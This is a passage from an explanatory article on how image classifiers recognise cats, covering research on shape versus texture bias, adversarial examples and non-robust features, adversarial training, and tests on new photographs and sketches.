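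where the sum runs over all positions p. A large value means that the two features tend to occur in the same places. Because of the sum, G contains no information about where those places are, so it describes a texture and not a shape. The computer then changes the pixels of a picture little by little until its arrangement resembles that of the cat photograph and its G resembles that of the elephant skin.

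The experimenters made five images for each of the 256 pairings of 16 shapes with 16 textures, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture belonged to the same category. Ten of the study's 97 participants took part in this main experiment. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

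Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,200 conflict images. It gives the shape's category for 180 of them, the texture's category for 420, and some other category for the remaining 600. Its shape bias is 180/(180 + 420), or 30%. A second network also gives 180 shape answers, but it gives only 20 texture answers and matches neither cue in the other 1,000 images. Its shape bias is 180/(180 + 20), or 90%, although it recognised no more shapes than the first.

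People had a shape bias of 95.9%. All four networks preferred texture, with shape biases of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a control experiment, the researchers asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the category of the texture. These people still gave many shape answers, so they apparently found the shape hard to ignore.

The preference for texture could have come from the networks' design or from the photographs they were trained on. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One cat might have the texture of a Van Gogh sky and the next that of a watercolour, so texture no longer predicted the label. The researchers used a different, faster kind of style transfer than they had for the conflict images, so that a network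 could not do well on those images just because it had trained on the same method.

After training on these pictures, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. Its design had not changed, so a CNN does not have to prefer texture but learns to from ordinary photographs, in which texture is a reliable cue. The retrained network was also more accurate than the standard one under most kinds of noise and distortion, none of which had appeared in its training, though it was less accurate on blurred pictures. On ordinary ImageNet photographs its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets together and then again on ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%.

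### Recognising photographs from tiny patches

If texture is such a reliable cue in photographs, a network that can use only texture should still classify them well. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, two members of the same group, had built networks called BagNets to test this. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each unit can respond only to a small square of the image, 9 by 9 pixels in the most restricted version. A square that size covers about 0.16% of a standard ImageNet picture, enough for a tuft of fur or the edge of an eye but not a whole head. The network can add up evidence from many such squares, but it can't use their arrangement.

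Geirhos and colleagues report top-5 accuracy for these networks, which counts an answer as correct if the attached label is among the five most probable ones. The BagNet with 9-pixel squares scored 70.0% on ImageNet. Larger squares of 17 and 33 pixels gave 80.3% and 86.4%, and an unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. (For cats, top-5 is a lenient measure. A network that could tell that the animal was a cat, but had no idea which kind, could get full marks by listing all five domestic-cat labels.)

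On the repainted pictures, the BagNet with 9-pixel squares scored only 10.0%, even after training on such pictures, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. So the repainted pictures still contained usable global shape, the arrangement of the whole object, but small patches were no longer enough to identify the object.

BagNets check for a large number of simple, shallow patterns, which is what Chapman suspects all image classifiers do. Their scores show that this is enough to label most photographs correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 may not work the same way, since it can use the whole picture and gets some of its accuracy from doing so.

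### Is the conflict test fair?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* became one of the best-known results about image classifiers, and its test became a standard measure. Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the test had been stacked against the networks. They made three objections:

- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a picture contains much more elephant skin than cat.
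- The textures are not pure. They bring along colours and parts of objects, so that in an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, bits of chair are visible.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Wolff and Wolff (2022) had already measured how much the background matters in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They took the original conflict images and painted everything outside the object white. The shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its width. Shrinking favours shape because a cat at half the width keeps half the length of its outline but only a quarter of the area of its elephant-skin texture.

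Wolff and Wolff think that networks rely on whichever cue takes up more pixels and varies less, rather than favouring texture in particular. They trained small networks on artificial pictures, each containing two of ten items such as a plus sign, a red disc or a patch of wavy lines. Then they combined items from different classes to see which one determined the network's answer. It was usually the larger item, whether that was a shape, a colour or a texture. When they swapped the sizes, the preferences reversed.

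Their measurements also include a real example of the problem with the shape-bias formula. With images at half size, the network's answer matched either the shape or the texture for 57.1% of the images, and 87.7% of those answers matched the shape, so it labelled about 50% of all images by shape. At a quarter of the original size, its shape bias was slightly higher, at 89.1%, but it labelled only about 38% of all images by shape. The network had become worse at recognising shapes, but its shape bias rose because the number of answers matching the texture fell by an even larger proportion.

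Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found a similar effect of the background with a test modelled on experiments with children. From about the age of two, children who learn a new word for an object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. For networks, each trial used three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The researchers computed an embedding for each picture and checked whether the shape match or the texture match was closer to the anchor. This test needs no labels and discards no answers.

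An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match only about 2% of the time with the original backgrounds. As the researchers faded the background to white, every network they tested chose the shape match more often. The ResNet-50 rose to slightly more than half the time, while CLIP and other vision transformers reached 70 to 80%.

The objection about the background is therefore correct about the networks' scores. The 22% figure depends as much on how the experimenters made the pictures as on the network. But the ten people saw the same pictures, with elephant skin all over the background, and hardly ever answered "elephant". Even with a white background, Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-50 followed the texture in a third of the cases that counted. People seem to work out which part of a picture is the object and then judge that part by its shape, and the network does much less of this.

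Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment but did not show people any conflict images, so we can't tell how much the icons influenced the original result. The icons seem unlikely to account for most of a shape bias of 95.9%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object, more basically, that a conflict test measures which cue a network prefers, not how much it relies on each. A network might follow the elephant skin when the two cues disagree and still recognise an ordinary cat perfectly well without its fur. So they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

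The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with great confidence. They removed colour by turning the photographs grey. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing fur but preserving strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. To disrupt local shape, the contours of small parts such as an ear, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. Twenty people did the same task as the networks and saw each photograph in only one version.

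The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled (global shape) | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled (local shape) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
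| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the older experiment made this look like a preference for texture. Training the same design with a modern procedure, which distorts the training pictures in more varied ways, more than doubled the 28%. CLIP's results were the closest to people's in every column.

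Two details of the method make the contrast between 80% and 28% less impressive than it looks. The filter did not remove texture. By the researchers' own measurements, with almost the same settings, it left about half of the fine variation in the pictures, whereas shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the edge structure. The network therefore lost much more of one cue than of the other. The scoring rule also counted a network's answer only if the category had a probability above 50%. When the researchers simply took the most probable answer, the figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%. (Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.)

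Still, the drop is large, so an ordinary ResNet-50 is probably not just counting tufts of fur. The conflict test could not show this. Shuffling would barely affect a BagNet with 9-pixel squares, because roughly six in ten of its squares would lie entirely inside a tile and look the same as before, but ResNet-50 fails on most of the shuffled pictures. It seems to need patterns larger than a tuft and smaller than a cat, such as an eye with the fur around it. That would also explain how the cut-up cat of 2016 could still be classified as a tabby, provided the pieces were big enough.

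The answer varies with the label, too. Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet labels and found that the network depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. The exceptions included the zebra, the spider's web and the stone wall, which people might also describe by their pattern.

The two groups disagree less about global shape than the titles of their papers suggest. The standard ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy when large tiles were rearranged, so it makes little use of the arrangement of the whole animal in ordinary photographs. But people lost even less, about 3.5%. A person can still recognise a cat when its face is in one corner and its tail in another. Neither result shows whether a network can use the whole arrangement when it has to.

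### The same pieces in a different order

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of an image's pieces. A visual anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only adds up evidence from the pieces must give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong.

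An image generator made the anagrams. Such generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a description. At every step, the researchers used the generator to find a correction that would make the picture look more like the first animal. They also rearranged the pieces, found a correction that would make the result look more like the second animal, and put that correction back in the original order. Adding the two corrections together gradually produced pieces that form one animal in the original order and the other when rearranged.

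The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal, including cats. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would succeed 1.2% of the time. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right (16.67%), while the three BagNets got between one and four. The BagNets would have done better if the joins between pieces had revealed the answer.

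A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did little better than ResNet-50, at 23.61%. SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, scored 77.78% with a transformer of the same type and size. Both transformers were about 75% accurate on ImageNet, so the difference did not show up in the usual measure. The best of the 86 networks scored nearly as well as the people who took the test. These top networks included several vision-language models and versions of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels or text (the researchers used an added final layer to get its answers).

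This shows that some image networks can use the arrangement of a whole animal. The reason they can is less clear. Doshi and colleagues credit the training objective, but SigLIP and DINOv2 also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra data.

The researchers looked inside some of the networks to check that the arrangement was responsible. A transformer divides an image into small patches and combines information from different patches. When the researchers restricted this to nearby patches in the middle layers of DINOv2, its score collapsed, but restricting it to distant patches hardly changed the score. They also compared embeddings layer by layer. In a large vision-language model, pictures made of the same pieces started out similar, but by the last layers two wolves made of different pieces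 were closer together than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, the pictures with shared pieces remained the more similar pair in every layer.

Training on repainted photographs, which had raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, had little or no effect on the anagram score. This casts doubt on the earlier interpretation of that result. The training made the network rely less on texture, which alone would have raised its shape bias, even if the network had become no better at recognising how an animal's parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture had influenced the retrained network, and these were often still small fragments.

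The anagrams look like paintings, but their style probably doesn't explain why ResNet-50 did badly on them. Networks trained on painted textures should have had less trouble with the style, and they scored about the same.

### Shape bias in larger and newer models

A shape bias of 20 to 40% is no longer typical of the strongest image models. In 2023, Google researchers led by Mostafa Dehghani reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters trained on about four billion images. ViT-22B is a classifier, and its training images had not been repainted.

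Image generators rely even more on shape. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned several of them into classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2024). They added noise to a picture and had the generator remove it once for each possible label, using the label as the description. The label that produced the most accurate reconstruction counted as the answer. With this method, Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, higher than that of people.

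These models differ from a ResNet-50 in size, design and training data as well as in what they learned to do. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the last of these. They made use of the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which leaves the overall level of the scores free to carry other information. In their networks, it expresses how probable the picture itself is:

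$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Here s<sub>k</sub>(x) is the score for label k, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to one. The same network can then be trained to label pictures, to estimate which pictures are likely, or to do both, and a single setting controls the balance between the two tasks.

Shape bias rose steadily as training put more weight on judging how probable a picture is, and it came close to 70% in the best mixtures of this task and labelling. Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that a patch of fur is often enough to choose a label, but a picture is only probable if its parts fit together. They also altered conflict images in small steps towards versions that a network rated as more probable. In networks with enough training on probability, the borrowed texture faded, the shape remained, and the number of shape answers increased.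 In a network trained only to label, the alterations had almost no effect.

The same paper mentions a simpler explanation for part of the generators' advantage. Other researchers found in 2026 that slightly blurring pictures before showing them to ordinary classifiers also makes the classifiers more shape-biased and more like people. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves outlines mostly intact. If that is enough to make a model more shape-biased, some of the high scores reflect a lack of detail in the model's input rather than a better grasp of shape.

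A vision-language model's shape bias can depend on the wording of the question it is asked. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by asking about shape or about texture. The images were the same each time, so information about both cues must have reached the part of the model that produces the answer. For a model like this, shape bias partly measures how it interprets the question. A person shown a cat with elephant skin and asked "what is this?" also has to guess what the experimenter wants to know.

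### Why a preference for shape is not a concept

Tartaglini and colleagues found that ResNet-50s with random weights, which have learned nothing, were fairly strongly shape-biased in their test, more so than the trained ResNet-50. One likely reason is that two pictures with the same outline in the same place share many pixels. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions to check this, the preference for shape became more variable but did not disappear. Training did increase the preference when the shapes and textures were new to all the networks, but a test on which untrained networks can score well is still poor evidence that a network has learned a concept.

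More shape bias can also make a network worse at telling animals apart. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard CNN with a version that relies more on shape because its units cover wider areas. They retrained only the final layer of each on several small image datasets. The shape-biased version did slightly better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse on photographs of dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). The same would probably apply to cats, since a tabby and an Egyptian cat differ largely in their coats. A person who ignored fur would also know less about cats.

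The conflict test also depends on the assumption that "cat" is the better answer. The picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, so it shows neither a normal cat nor a normal elephant. "Cat" is a sensible answer because body shape is a better guide to an animal's kind than its surface is. Shaved cats and hairless breeds are still cats. A person can give this reason, and can also withdraw the answer on learning that the object is a cushion, but the test records only the answer.

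Shape is as much a part of a cat's appearance as fur. A network that followed outlines perfectly would have a shape bias of 100%, but it would still label a bronze statue of a cat "cat" because it relied on appearance, as the 2015 network did when it labelled a sofa "jaguar".

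## Can "cat" be learned from patterns that people do not see?

Networks respond to patterns that people don't see, as well as to visible features such as a cat's outline and fur. Researchers discovered this in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs so slightly that they looked the same to a person, yet a network that had labelled the originals correctly gave the new versions completely different labels. A picture of a lion, for example, could be labelled "library". The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples.

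### One step along the gradient

The calculation that adjusts a network's weights during training can also adjust the pixels of a picture. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make a label more probable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that needs only one step. Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a photograph x of a tabby "grey fox". For a chosen target label t, the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the step as

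$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

Here L is the loss the network would have if the picture were labelled "grey fox". The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every number in the picture goes up or down by exactly ε. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Stronger attacks take many small steps, and after each step they move the picture back towards the original if it has changed too much.

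Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by arguing that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so that thousands of tiny influences add up. The ResNet-50 that gave "tabby cat" 71.1% and "grey fox" 17.3% had a gap of about 1.4 between the two scores. Its input had 150,528 numbers, and if each moves by 1/255, the movements total 590. To close the gap, it would be enough if taking one number from zero to full brightness shifted the gap by 0.0024 on average. Random noise of the same size would do very little, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the numbers had equal influence, the coordinated change would be about 388 times as strong, which is the square root of 150,528. (A real network is only roughly linear, so these figures are an illustration.)

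This explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why a change computed on one network often fools another with different weights, and often into the same wrong label. If adversarial examples exploited random faults, two networks trained separately should have different faults.

### Dogs labelled "cat"

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks share these weaknesses because they have learned the same real patterns in the photographs. They use "feature" more broadly than for something a network has learned: it can be any measurement f(x) that turns a picture into a number. With only two labels, let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

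$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0$$

Suppose a measurement of ear shape averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, and a small change to a photograph can shift it by at most 0.1. This measurement is robust, because cats still average at least 0.7 after the change. A measurement of a very fine pattern might average 0.3 for cats, but a small change could shift it by 0.5. It is useful on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can lower the average for cats to −0.2, which indicates "dog".

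To test whether such non-robust features really help with ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful ones. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes including cats, and a part of ImageNet sorted into nine groups of animals. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original photographs.
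2. Choose a new label for each training photograph. In one version the choice is random. In the other, every photograph gets the next label on the list.
3. Take 100 small gradient steps towards the new label, keeping the total change so small that it averages about two of the 255 brightness levels.
4. Attach the new label to the altered photograph.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their proper labels.

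The list of ImageNet groups begins with dog, cat and frog, so in the second version every picture labelled "cat" looks like a dog to a person, and every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "frog". A network that learned from what people can see would get the ordinary photographs wrong.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, % correct | ImageNet animals, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
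| Altered towards a random label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards the next label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet column is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 labels behind the nine groups are breeds of dog. If the test set keeps those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Training on the altered pictures doesn't favour that answer, since in the second version the insect pictures are labelled "dog", but the ImageNet scores still depend heavily on dogs and very little on cats. CIFAR-10 is the better evidence because it has as many cats as dogs.

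A control experiment supports this interpretation. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the second version on CIFAR-10, but computed the changes on a network that they had trained to resist them. The changes hardly affected that network's answers, so they added little that went with the new label. A new network trained on these pictures gave only 5.8% of the ordinary test pictures their proper label and 65.5% the next label on the list, which shows that it had learned the visible but wrong rule. A network trained on the original set of altered pictures gave 43.7% their proper label and 16.2% the next one.

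So photographs of cats contain patterns that people overlook, and a network can learn a good deal about the label "cat" from those patterns alone. Some of them may be properties of the cat, such as the fine structure of its fur, and others properties of the photograph, such as traces of how websites compress pictures. Both kinds could be useful and non-robust as the two formulas define those terms, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Ears and outlines were useless or misleading in the altered training sets, so the experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary network ignores them.

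Evidence for invisible patterns also comes from experiments that involve no attack. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Dong Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs until only their finest detail remained and they looked plain grey to people. Networks trained on such images labelled about half of them correctly.

### Are they bugs after all?

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to reply. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result with their own code. The replies mostly questioned what the result meant.

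Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that visible cues had returned to the altered pictures. Random relabelling breaks the link between, for example, ear shape and the label. But nudging each picture towards its new label restores a faint link, which a network could use to learn how ear shape normally distinguishes cats from dogs. Goh tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, it got 23.5% of the ordinary test pictures right, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from visible cues. After training instead on pictures with each label moved to the next on the list, it got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection does not apply to the 43.7%.

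*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was 63.1% accurate, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained on this set classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. Wallace argues that a network's errors carry information about what it has learned. If it labels a horse on grass a frog, the error passes on the association between green and "frog", which is often correct.

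*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that Wallace's explanation restates the original hypothesis, because the new network could do well on ordinary photographs only if the features passed on to it were useful there. That seems right, but Wallace's result makes the experiment less mysterious. A network that has already learned from correct labels produces the changes, so information about real cats reaches the new network indirectly.

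The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered pictures to fool one network while ten similar networks still classified them correctly. These changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes made by the usual method fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his altered pictures, the new network got 2.5% of the ordinary labels right and followed the visible rule on 75.9% of the pictures, because the changes contained nothing it could learn from. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a particular network, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" to distinguish them from examples that exploit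 useful features.

Nakkiran's results with the usual method also depended a lot on the settings. When he limited the change to each number separately, the new network got 23.7% of the ordinary labels right but followed the visible rule on 40.4% of the pictures. When he limited the overall size of the change instead, those figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. So networks can learn the invisible patterns, but they don't always rely on them more than on what people see.

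Wrong labels may cause some of the faults. In a toy problem, Nakkiran trained a network to tell black pictures from white ones after giving a tenth of them the wrong label. A good rule could have withstood a change of 0.9 to every pixel value, but once the network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed almost all its answers. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, including the tigers labelled "tiger cat", but nobody has shown that they have the same effect.

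### Certain about nothing

An attacker can also start without a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) repeatedly altered pictures at random and, for each ImageNet label, kept the version to which the network AlexNet gave the highest probability. When each pixel could change independently, the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet gave a probability of at least 99% to pictures for 45 of the thousand labels, but the median across all labels was only 21.59%.

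A second method produced more regular pictures, with stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. After 5,000 rounds, the classifier's median confidence in the intended label reached 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs, and many pictures scored above 99.99%. They looked like abstract designs to people who didn't know the intended label.

Cats and dogs were the exception, with lower probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet has so many pictures of these animals that the network may have learned them better. Alternatively, a picture that raises the score for one breed may also raise the scores for similar breeds, and since softmax probabilities add up to one, no single breed can then reach 99%. If the probabilities of all the cat labels added up to nearly 100%, that would favour the second explanation, because the network would have given "cat" as a whole as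 high a probability as it gave other categories.

These pictures aren't entirely meaningless. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" has orange on blue. The evolutionary algorithm only had to produce features that set the label apart from the other 999, not the whole object. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of a picture's repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, which suggests that it was adding up evidence from parts. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people some of the pictures along with the network's label and a random alternative. Most people chose the network's label well above chance, though choosing between two labels is much easier than naming a picture unprompted.

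### Do the same changes affect people?

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues asked the same question about altered photographs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed changes that fooled many networks at once and showed people the altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by visual noise. The viewers had to choose quickly between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the change pushed the picture towards the wrong label than when the same change was added upside down, so the pattern itself misled them, not just the loss of picture quality. However, the changes, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, were much larger than in most attacks on networks.

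In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. Participants might see two copies of a photograph of a vase, one altered until networks labelled it "cat" and the other until they labelled it "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat. Both copies looked like a vase, and people generally felt that they were guessing. They still chose the "cat" copy slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels.

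People are therefore somewhat sensitive to these patterns too, so "invisible" is a little too strong a word for them. The change only slightly biases people when they have to choose, but it can make a network classify the vase as a cat with almost complete confidence. Changes that work on many networks are also the most likely to contain real features of cats, so these results fit well with the proposal of Ilyas and colleagues. Changes like Nakkiran's, which work on only one network, would probably have no effect on people.

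### Training a network to resist

The standard defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on each photograph, the procedure first searches for the small change that makes the loss largest, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered version:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. A feature that an attacker can reverse no longer helps, so the network has to rely on others. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, training this way reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.3% to 90.8%, but raised accuracy under attack from zero to 70.9%.

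They also showed that part of the weakness comes from the training pictures. They used a resistant network to remake the training set so that, as far as possible, only the features that network used remained useful. An ordinary network trained on the new set was 85.4% accurate on ordinary pictures. Under a weaker attack it was 48.2% accurate, compared with 4.5% for a network trained in the same way on the original pictures.

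People can see the remaining features. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who computed changes to pictures that would fool resistant networks. The changes had to be larger, about 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by 130, but they also changed what people thought they saw in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. To make a resistant network mistake one animal for another, the attack had to add something that looked like the second animal.

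Resistance is still far from complete. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two of which were among the 24 highest-ranked on the public leaderboard RobustBench in February 2025. The best, a Swin-L transformer, classified 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to four brightness levels. Training on images paired with text doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can also follow the gradient of CLIP's similarity scores, and Chengzhi Mao and colleagues reported in 2022 that imperceptible changes greatly reduced its accuracy.

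Reznik and colleagues then asked whether resistant networks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the four networks labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while a person's answer matched the majority of the other viewers about 86% of the time.

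The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. When two networks give opposite answers, every viewer agrees with exactly one of them, so the four scores had to average 50% whatever people answered. The result shows only that none of the four clearly matched people's answers better than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other resistant networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The networks that withstood attacks best did not match people's answers any better than the rest.

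Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images very close to a training photograph. Changing every pixel value by four brightness levels moves an image a distance of about 6, while two typical photographs are 130 apart. A drawing of a cat is far outside this small range around any training photograph, and so are most of the possible images between one photograph and another.

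## Does a network recognise drawn cats and cats in unusual photographs?

A line drawing of a cat lacks fur, colour and often a background, but people name it easily. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that people recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, and that some other primates can also recognise shapes in drawings.

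Researchers have built test sets that keep ImageNet's labels but change the pictures. Some contain new photographs of the same kind, others contain sketches, paintings or toys, and others show animals against backgrounds where they rarely appear. ImageNet contains very few images of the last two kinds, but the web images used to train a vision-language model may include many, which makes that model's scores harder to interpret.

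### New photographs gathered by the old recipe

The mildest test uses new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same years, had paid workers check them using the original instructions, and kept 10,000 as a set called ImageNetV2.

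Every network they tested did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, from 78.3% to 67.0%. One possible reason was that researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to do well on the same validation pictures. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

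$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Because the slope is greater than one, better networks lost slightly less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder to classify than the old ones. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the networks scored almost as well as they had on the original test set.

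Even that may overstate the problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues report that a later analysis found a statistical bias in how the new pictures were selected and estimated a drop of only 3.6% after correcting for it. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that classifiers fail on new cats, and better evidence that a few points of accuracy can depend on how clear the selected photographs are.

### Sketches, paintings and toys

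The people who collected ImageNet had instructions to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. For each of ImageNet's thousand labels, they searched Google for black-and-white images with the words "sketch of" and the label, and removed the wrong results by hand. The set has 50 pictures per label, including flipped and rotated copies where too few results remained.

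AlexNet got 12.0% of the sketches right. It labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound, a dog with long silky hair, as a mop with 74% probability. ResNet-50 made the same kind of error when it called the sketched cat a dalmatian.

Wang and colleagues tried to make AlexNet rely less on small patches. They attached a simple classifier that guessed the label separately from each small area of the picture, and trained the network to make these guesses fail while keeping its own answers correct. Accuracy on the sketches rose only to 13.1%. Discouraging a network from using local evidence evidently does little to help it use other evidence.

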